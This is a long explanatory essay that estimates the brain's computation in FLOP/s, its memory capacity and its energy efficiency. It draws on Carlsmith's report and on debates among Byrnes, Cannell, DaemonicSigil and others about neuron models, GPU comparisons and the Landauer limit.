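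Real synapses are more complicated than this. After an impulse, channels in the receiving cell open and then close over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for that response. The release of chemicals is also partly random, and a synapse may release them on fewer than one in ten impulses or on more than nine in ten. Random numbers take little computation to generate, and most network models leave the randomness out, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain uses it in some complex way. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP per event to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and anything nobody has thought of. The range for synapses is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, from 10¹³ events per second at 1 FLOP each to 10¹⁵ events per second at 100 FLOP each.

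This estimate counts computation at a synapse only when an impulse arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, typically each millisecond. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1,000 steps per second, even one FLOP per update comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the brain's computation depends on what happens at synapses between impulses, Carlsmith's range is too low by several orders of magnitude. Some neural processes are very precise in time. Neurons in an owl's auditory system, for example, respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, though such cases may be rare.

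### The decision to fire

Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a model may have to check a thousand times a second whether each neuron fires, while the average synapse receives at most one impulse a second. These two factors roughly cancel out, so the neurons' own calculations could matter too. The amount of computation needed then depends on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be.

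| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the currents of different ions | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 20 billion | about 2 × 10²¹ |

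Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. Simple models predict real neurons fairly well. In the studies he lists, they typically predict 60% to 80% of the impulses of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But in most of these experiments, researchers used cells in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its input.

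Dendrites can produce impulses of their own, which simple models leave out by treating dendrites as wires. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites produced impulses five to ten times as often as the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that modeling this might still take little computation. His reason was that dendrites form a tree, so the number of points where branches can do more than add up their inputs can't exceed the number of inputs.

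If an addition counts as 1 FLOP and a decision as 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendritic computation uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch uses 110 FLOP to add its 100 inputs and make its own decision, and the cell body uses another 20 to combine the ten results. The total rises to 1,120 FLOP, an increase of only 11%. Even with as many branch decisions as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

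The argument assumes a model that processes every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's synapse budget counts computation only when an impulse arrives. At one impulse per second per synapse, this neuron receives only about one impulse each millisecond. Adding 100 branch decisions every millisecond would increase that budget a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

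The last row of the table is the best evidence for a much higher figure. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a very detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, NMDA, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might work, and they were predicting individual impulses and voltages more exactly than the brain may need. Also, the amount of computation needed to predict a system is a poor guide to what the system can compute. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching one living neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Christiano is very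 skeptical that this would succeed.

### Learning, glia and slower signals

The brain also changes as it works, mainly by strengthening and weakening synapses. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per synaptic event for this. An update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP in Hebbian learning, a classic theory in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, uses about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. More elaborate second-order methods would use far more, but Carlsmith hadn't heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

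Some kinds of learning are also slow. In one study, adult mice lost and grew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) over two weeks. Energy use also suggests that learning needs only a modest amount of computation. Peter Lennie estimated that the neocortex uses more than half of its energy for ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. This comparison assumes that processes using more energy also need more computation, which may not be true in a simulation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that learning needs more computation, because the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses.

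Other cells and signals probably add less. The brain has about as many glia, its non-neuronal cells, as neurons, although for years most sources said there were ten times as many. Some glia clearly affect behavior, at least in zebrafish. But if each one did as much computation as a neuron, the total would only double, and they probably do much less, since a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides, larger signalling molecules that drift between cells, act slowly and are released rarely. A nerve ending may need to fire about 400 times to release one packet.

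Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between neurons, are harder to dismiss. A model might have to update them every millisecond, and they would then dominate the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, but a count showing that they are rare enough would be a stronger reason.

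### Why the count could be far too high

The same method greatly overestimates the capacity of a machine whose real capacity we know. A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about chips might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip can actually do about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Similarly, when programmers simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, at the level of its transistors, the simulation ran at 1 kilohertz, while the original chip ran at about 1 megahertz. The computer running the simulation had a clock a thousand times faster than the original chip's, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's cycles.

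Neurons may not be the brain's equivalent of transistors, so we can't assume that the V100 error applies to the brain. But the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions, which suggests that many neurons repeat the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. A digital computer could store each of those ten variables once. Carlsmith would have investigated this next if he had had more time, and he finds the reasons for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it.

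He is less convinced by the argument that people can do without parts of the brain. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have only mild impairments, if any. But the cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy, and tasks like performing neurosurgery may depend on it.

An estimate at the wrong level can also be too low. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything, and still couldn't meaningfully explain how it processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.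 The main obstacle was not a lack of computing power, which is a reason not to assume that the simple neuron models in his estimate are adequate.

### Large brain simulations

Simulations of whole brains need far more computation than Carlsmith's central figure. In 2009, a team that had simulated cortex on a supercomputer estimated that a human-scale version would need more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run in real time, more than twice what Fugaku can do. Izhikevich estimated that a real-time simulation would need about a million 384-gigahertz processors, which did not exist. Henry Markram, who led a large effort to simulate the brain in biological detail, estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2012, and later about 4 × 10²⁹ for a simulation of the brain's molecules.

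Markram's two figures are for the same organ and differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude. The difference comes entirely from the amount of detail, as it does in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of how computers might emulate a brain:

| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their impulses | 10¹⁸ |
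| The cells' chemistry (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most people at a workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary level to lie between the second and third rows, though people who attend such workshops are not a random sample. Researchers usually build brain simulations to study biology, so they include mechanisms that a machine doing the same intellectual work could omit. The amount of computation these simulations use therefore can't establish the minimum needed, and it can show that a given rate is enough only if the simulated brain can do what a real one does.

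### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method avoids the question of detail by starting with a job that computers can already do. Moravec, a roboticist, chose the retina, the neural tissue that does the first stage of visual processing. It takes in light through about 100 million receptor cells and sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second, or about 1,000 per second for each fibre. He multiplied this total by about 100,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

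Carlsmith's shorter account of his project, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), shows how much Moravec's estimate depends on the method of scaling from the retina to the whole brain. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, so Moravec's retina figure could imply anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

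Retinas also do more than Moravec assumed. They anticipate motion, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Later researchers trained neural networks to predict how real retinal cells fire in response to natural images. Scaled up to a million cells, these networks would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The same scaling factors give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Part of the increase reflects work that Moravec left out, but some may be waste, because nobody has shown that a network using much less computation would fail. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers and treats them as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The retina is also an unrepresentative sample of the brain, since it is more specialized and changes less with experience.

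Comparing the visual cortex with an image classifier gives lower estimates. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only classified pictures, the whole brain would need just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the classifier fails on altered images that wouldn't fool a person. If classification is a hundredth of the visual cortex's work, the estimate for the whole brain rises to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nobody knows the right fraction, so this comparison is a poor way to choose between estimates.

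The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move around. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that the brain passes between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals per second along its connections. In a small sample of computers, the ratio of computation to communication was roughly 600 FLOP per signal. If the ratio is the same in brains, the estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers choose how to balance arithmetic and communication in a computer, and the balance in brains may be very different. Carlsmith hadn't checked these estimates and discusses them mostly to encourage further work.

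### Rival estimates

Many older estimates mostly repeat one calculation, so they provide little independent support for a figure near Carlsmith's. From the late 1980s on, writers multiplied the number of synapses by an average firing rate and assigned some unit of computation to each impulse. If counting impulses is the wrong approach, all of these estimates are wrong. They range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mostly because the writers chose different synapse counts and firing rates. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 100 impulses per second and got 10¹⁷. With Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, the same calculation gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

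Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher number assumes that neurons in general have as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks one FLOP per event is enough, citing a model in which dendrites mostly do simple logic, such as checking whether two inputs arrive together. He would cut the total by a further factor of perhaps 100, because programmers could write the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons, as with the calculator. He admits that he doesn't justify the size of that factor, but his bound of 10¹⁴ doesn't depend on it.

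Byrnes also considers a mature AGI, a system with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the method behind it became widely known. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run it at human speed.

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, accepts the count of about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. He thinks the number of synapses and how often they receive impulses leave little room for a very different figure. He disagrees with Byrnes about how much computation a GPU would need to match it. GPUs are fast at multiplying full grids of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell estimates that a grid holding the same network would have 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, and would need updating 100 times a second, so a GPU would have to perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,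 a thousand times the brain's 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in 2015 that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, counting computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. This was nearly two million times the practical speed he gave for the fastest supercomputer of 2013. Some other writers got similar figures by counting proteins or microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. These estimates are too high if most of that activity has no effect on the signals neurons send, or if a computer can summarize the effect with little computation. Dettmers's figure is harder to dismiss because a different method, using the network built by Beniaguev and colleagues, gives the same order of magnitude.

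### How much the brain stores

A machine as capable as the brain would also need enough memory, and estimates of that differ even more than estimates of computation. Cannell puts the brain's memory at roughly 10¹⁵ bits (about 100 terabytes), or around ten bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes originally thought that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes (10¹¹ bits), or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

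Byrnes reached his figure by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes after compression and would still hold a hundred times more information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on than any person. A person would then hold about 1 gigabyte of such information. He thinks this kind of knowledge takes up around a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that a person would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which already seemed a little high to him.

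The argument depends mostly on the hundredfold guess, and one reader objected that this guess assumes the answer. Nobody knows how much information human-level language ability needs, so GPT-3 can't show that it needs very little. In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would take about 3 gigabytes, possibly much more.

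Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the brain's storage capacity, as a count of synapses does, or the information it holds. Cannell agrees that the information is probably much less than 100 terabytes, but argues that a fast machine would still need the larger capacity because compressed information takes more computation to use. A small network that uses all its parameters for every answer can hold the same knowledge as a larger one that uses only those it needs, but the larger one does less computation each time. Byrnes replies that if the brain gained much from this, it should get far more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, and his rough comparison favors GPT-3 by a factor of ten. Cannell's comparison puts the two about level. Both comparisons assume that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 is similar to a third of a second of human thought, which is hard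 to test.

Byrnes also accepts that spare capacity helps with learning. A network may need to be large to keep track of many unlikely ideas until evidence supports a few of them, and engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. He also considers it critical that an AGI keep learning while it works. But he guesses that updating those unlikely ideas accounts for less than 1% of the brain's synaptic events, and that a machine could do the rest using a much smaller, compressed store of its main beliefs.

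The amount of memory needed determines how much hardware is enough. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could hold Byrnes's original estimate of 10 gigabytes and read all of it 100 times a second. Storing 100 gigabytes would take five such cards. Byrnes has kept his 75% estimate for a single card, partly because he had already allowed for errors of this size. He also thinks that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a reminder before they recognize a picture they have seen. A 100-terabyte network would fill more than 4,000 of these cards, even if a single card could do the arithmetic fast enough.

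## Energy use of the brain, of computer chips and at the physical limit

People who call the brain efficient usually mean that it runs on about 20 watts, while a single data-centre chip draws several hundred. Power alone doesn't measure how much computation each does. Whether the brain does more computation per joule than a chip depends mostly on which estimate of the brain's computation is right. How close either comes to the limits of physics depends on what kinds of computer the comparison allows.

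### Where the brain's 20 watts go

A neuron uses energy to maintain a voltage across its membrane. Pumps in the membrane push sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) out and pull potassium ions in, which keeps the inside about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. When the neuron fires, channels open and ions rush across the membrane, and the pumps have to move them back. Ions also leak through the membrane, so a neuron uses energy even when it isn't firing.

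Researchers can't directly measure the energy each of these processes uses, so they estimate it from how many ions the process moves and how much energy it takes to pump them back. In Peter Lennie's estimate for the neocortex, which Carlsmith cites, neurons use 28% of the total energy for holding their resting voltage, 13% for the impulses themselves and 13% for reversing the ion flows that impulses cause. Glia, the non-neuronal cells, use another 10% for holding their own resting voltage. The remaining 36% goes to everything else, including learning and upkeep such as making proteins and fats.

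Other budgets divide the total differently. Howarth and colleagues attribute only 15% to resting voltages and assume that upkeep takes 25% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter. For the whole brain, Carlsmith cites a loose estimate of 40% for upkeep. In their 2001 budget for signalling in grey matter, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin assigned far more energy to neurons than to glia, which is consistent with the distribution of mitochondria, the source of most of a cell's ATP. They assumed that neurons fire four times a second on average, at least four times the rate Carlsmith settled on. At a lower rate, impulses would use a smaller share of the energy, leaving a larger share for resting voltages.

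These budgets give a rough estimate of the energy each impulse uses. If 86 billion neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, and Lennie's two 13% shares hold for the whole brain, then about 5 watts power 9 to 86 billion impulses a second, and each uses 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. That is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, where kT is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion.

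It's debatable how much of the brain's 20 watts to count as power used for computation. Leaving out upkeep would reduce the figure to about 12 watts. A stricter count would also leave out the energy that neurons spend on sending their results to other neurons, and include only what they spend on combining their inputs. But a computer chip has to move its results around too, and its power rating includes that. The fairest simple comparison counts all the power that the brain and the chip use.

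### Operations per joule

Dividing a rate of computation by power gives operations per joule. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures for Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU at the time. The H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second using over 500 watts, which is somewhat under 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The table compares this efficiency with the low, middle and high estimates from Carlsmith's count of the brain's signals.

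| Estimate of the brain's computation | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with an H100 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | H100 about 4 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain about 25 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain about 2,500 times more efficient |

The brain and the H100 are equally efficient if the brain performs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range. Ho and colleagues cite a trend of GPU energy efficiency doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a chip four years newer than the H100 would match the brain's efficiency if the brain performs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Steven Byrnes considers a conservative upper bound. Accepting his bound is therefore already reason to doubt that the brain is more efficient than such a chip, though an estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would make it nearly a thousand times more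 efficient.

The H100's figure is a peak that real programs rarely reach. However, the chip could do more operations per joule if it used fewer bits for each number, as synapses apparently do.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a post about a contest to check Jacob Cannell's arguments, thinks the whole comparison is unsound. An outsider can test a chip's FLOP/s by giving it a million pairs of numbers to multiply and checking the results, but a synaptic event has no such result to check, and no one can give the brain a million multiplications to do. Someone who takes five minutes to multiply two long numbers on paper uses 6,000 joules on a single operation, and by that measure the H100 is more than a thousand trillion times as efficient. The table is therefore best read as comparing the arithmetic a chip actually does with the arithmetic a computer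 would need to imitate the brain. It can't show how efficiently a machine might do the brain's job by some other method.

A chip spends much of its energy on moving data. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, one 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Sending a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 10 picojoules, and fetching one from the separate memory chips takes about 80, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Chips remain efficient only when they use each number many times after fetching it.

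Brains store a connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, so they never have to fetch it. At 20 watts and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, a brain uses 0.2 picojoules per event, close to what the chip uses for arithmetic alone. Cannell calculated in *Brain Efficiency* that a GPU would use almost 3,000 joules to read 10¹⁵ bits from memory 3 centimetres away, or 300 kilowatts to read all of them 100 times a second. Ho and colleagues' figure for the energy per bit gives 500 kilowatts, so the estimate seems sound. But if a thousand copies of the same network share each fetch, the power per copy drops to a few hundred watts. That works as long as the copies all have identical connections, which would stop being true if each one learned from its own experience.

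### The Landauer limit

Nearly all computers erase information as they run, and physics sets a lower limit on the energy this turns into heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, has fallen by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

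The brain runs at about 310 kelvin and gives up its heat to the blood and skull, so cooler air outside the head doesn't lower the minimum energy for erasing a bit. At 310 kelvin that minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

Carlsmith's limit method turns this into a ceiling on FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. A computer on the brain's energy budget could therefore do at most 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Real circuits also erase intermediate results, which lowers the ceiling. The most efficient multiplier design that Carlsmith found erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, for a ceiling of about 10¹⁹.

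The ceiling is most useful for checking very high estimates. Tim Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s leaves only seven erasures for each operation, fewer than the simplest 8-bit operation needs. Henry Markram's 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a molecular simulation is more than 50 million times the brain's entire erasure budget, which suggests that most of that arithmetic would track chemistry that isn't part of the brain's computation. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election at the population of the world. He still thought it was a helpful answer to people who say we have no idea how much computation the brain performs.

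Even so, this method could underestimate the brain's computation, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, and a computation doesn't have to erase any. For example, a computer can multiply two nonzero numbers and keep one of them, so it can recover the other by division. In theory, any program can run using only reversible steps like this, with modestly more time and memory. Reversible steps have no minimum energy, so if the brain used them, it could do far more computation than its heat suggests.

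To close the gap, Carlsmith must also assume that a useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step. Kaplan and the physicist Jess Riedel both expected something like this to be true. Riedel argued that perception discards information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain may need them only to decide whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Paul Christiano was less sure, because if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms early on, brains might have depended on them from the start.

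The heat that neurons give off is better evidence that the brain is not a reversible computer. A reversible computer would need extremely precise parts that waste almost no energy, whereas a neuron dissipates 10¹⁰ kT per impulse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, and he expects estimates based on Landauer's limit to be much too high. Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), also thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes near the limit. A brain that wastes most of its energy has less left for computing, so the ceiling is more likely to hold. But the argument now depends on facts about neurons, and the limit method was appealing because it seemed to need only physics.

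### How much further ordinary chips can go

No useful computer comes close to the Landauer limit. The V100, the GPU that Carlsmith used as a reference, uses about a billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit on each FLOP. Much of that energy use is unavoidable with anything like CMOS, the technology in today's chips. Ho and colleagues estimated how far CMOS could improve if engineers optimized only for energy use.

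They began with the transistors. A switch using only the thermal minimum of energy would flip at random, so they allowed ten to a hundred times more to make it reliable. Their range was 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. Then they counted the switches needed to multiply two 4-bit numbers, a very simple operation. A well-designed circuit needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them change state each time, so the minimum is around 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. Together, the two ranges give 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

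Chips also use energy to charge the wires that carry their signals. The energy depends on the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre (how much charge it holds per volt) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in one or two decades. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and a better insulator could help by at most a factor of four. With wires and leakage included, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

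The H100's 2 × 10¹² operations per joule is more than 2,000 times lower than that, but the two figures are for different precisions. By Ho and colleagues' rule of thumb, a 16-bit multiplier needs sixteen times as many transistors as a 4-bit one, and adjusting for this leaves a gap of about 150 times. At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

A computer at this limit could do 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second on a fifth of a watt, a hundredth of what the brain uses. If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations per second, the computer would need 21 watts to match it, about as much as the brain uses. Four bits is a reasonable choice because the one measurement of synapses that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits. The estimate has a wide margin of error and excludes reversible computing. According to Carlsmith's similarly rough reading of a chart by the engineer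 Michael Frank, computers now use 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit for each bit they erase, and engineers expect progress to level off somewhere between 10³ and 10⁵ times the limit.

### Yudkowsky, Cannell and the brain's distance from the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times (nearly six orders of magnitude) less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. His main evidence was that neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of their branches to send one signal. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient but has had more than 1.5 billion years to evolve. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and says that Yudkowsky is out of his depth. Cannell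 thinks the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

They disagree partly because they mean different limits. The table shows how much more computation a computer could do than the brain on the same 20 watts, assuming the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| What the 20-watt computer may do | Most FLOP/s it could reach | Advantage over the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Erase 8 bits per 8-bit operation, at exactly the Landauer limit | 9 × 10²⁰ | about 900,000 times |
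| Erase 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, at exactly the limit | 10¹⁹ | about 10,000 times |
| Use the best possible CMOS chip, at 4 bits | 9 × 10¹⁶ | about 90 times |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is close to the first row, and Cannell's claim fits the last. If the synapses need 8 bits, the advantage in the last row shrinks to roughly 25 times, because an 8-bit multiplier is about four times as large. The brain is therefore between one and two orders of magnitude from the best conventional chip. This gap is a little larger than Cannell thinks but much smaller than six orders of magnitude.

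Cannell reaches his own figure in three steps, which concern reliability, precision and wiring. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed all three in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

Cannell argues that a switch running at the bare Landauer energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. He puts the energy needed for reliable switching at about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 50 times the limit. DaemonicSigil replied that a computer has to put that much energy into a bit but doesn't have to lose it. It can in principle recover all but kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses the whole amount, and that he had meant only those. He seems to be right about conventional computers, since 1 electronvolt falls in the middle of Ho and colleagues' range.

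Precision matters because Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by the size of a current. A current made of few ions is noisy, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many ions. An 8-bit multiplication therefore takes roughly 65,000 ions and 6,000 electronvolts. The brain's synapses would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell thinks the whole brain uses. DaemonicSigil objected that a computer need not multiply in analogue, and that the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is under 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less.

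A practical digital multiplier would need much more than that. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 3,000 transistors for 8 bits. At 1 electronvolt each, that is 3,000 electronvolts if all switch and 300 if a tenth do. So digital circuits might beat Cannell's analogue minimum by a factor of two to twenty, which is useful but far from 20,000. His assumption of 8 bits is more questionable. Cannell himself cites measurements of about 5 bits in one part of the brain. By his own rule, three fewer bits cut the energy 64-fold, which would make the brain look much more wasteful. He answers that the minority of very precise synapses account for most of the energy, and that learning needs more precision than other work.

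In a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), another critic asked how a synapse that releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one impulse could be near any limit. Cannell replied that, besides passing on a bit, the synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that the molecules give it the precision to do so. This is plausible, but it assumes that the synapse makes good use of the precision, which is much of what the critics doubt.

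The wiring step is the weakest. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next and use at least the minimum energy for each copy. The model gives about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule) to send a bit one millimetre at 1 volt, and about 10 femtojoules at 0.1 volts. It gives about 1 watt for the brain's wiring. Cannell takes the model's close match with real chips as support for it.

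DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Byrnes objected that the tiles don't correspond to anything in a real wire. When the voltage rises at one end of a short chip wire, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire, so neighbouring tiles never hold different bits and there is nothing to erase. A contestant called spxtr then calculated a counterexample from the specifications of a commercial coaxial cable. If 1 watt is put into 100 metres of the cable, about 0.9 watts turns to heat, but the cable can in principle carry 160 billion bits per second. The heat comes to 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum.

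Cannell's number is about right for the wires on a chip because of their capacitance and voltage, which engineers can trade against size and speed. It isn't a law of thermodynamics. Ho and colleagues give a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre for chip wires, so charging a millimetre of wire to 1 volt takes 100 femtojoules. Coaxial cable disproves the supposed law, but it is far too thick to use inside a chip or a brain, so it doesn't show how to build a better chip.

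The contest described in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* began with a $250 prize for serious checking of Cannell's claims. DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors, eventually received $150 each, and Cannell contributed part of the money. The organizer, a self-described layman on these questions, rewarded new technical arguments and didn't rule on who was right. He said he had moved from great sympathy with Cannell to much more skepticism, and that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

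Cannell also conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. With that qualification, a weaker version of his claim holds even without the tile model. A conventional computer that did as many operations as the brain, at similar precision, probably couldn't use thousands of times less energy. Yudkowsky's figure is reasonable for the thermodynamic limit, but nobody knows how to build a computer that reaches that limit.

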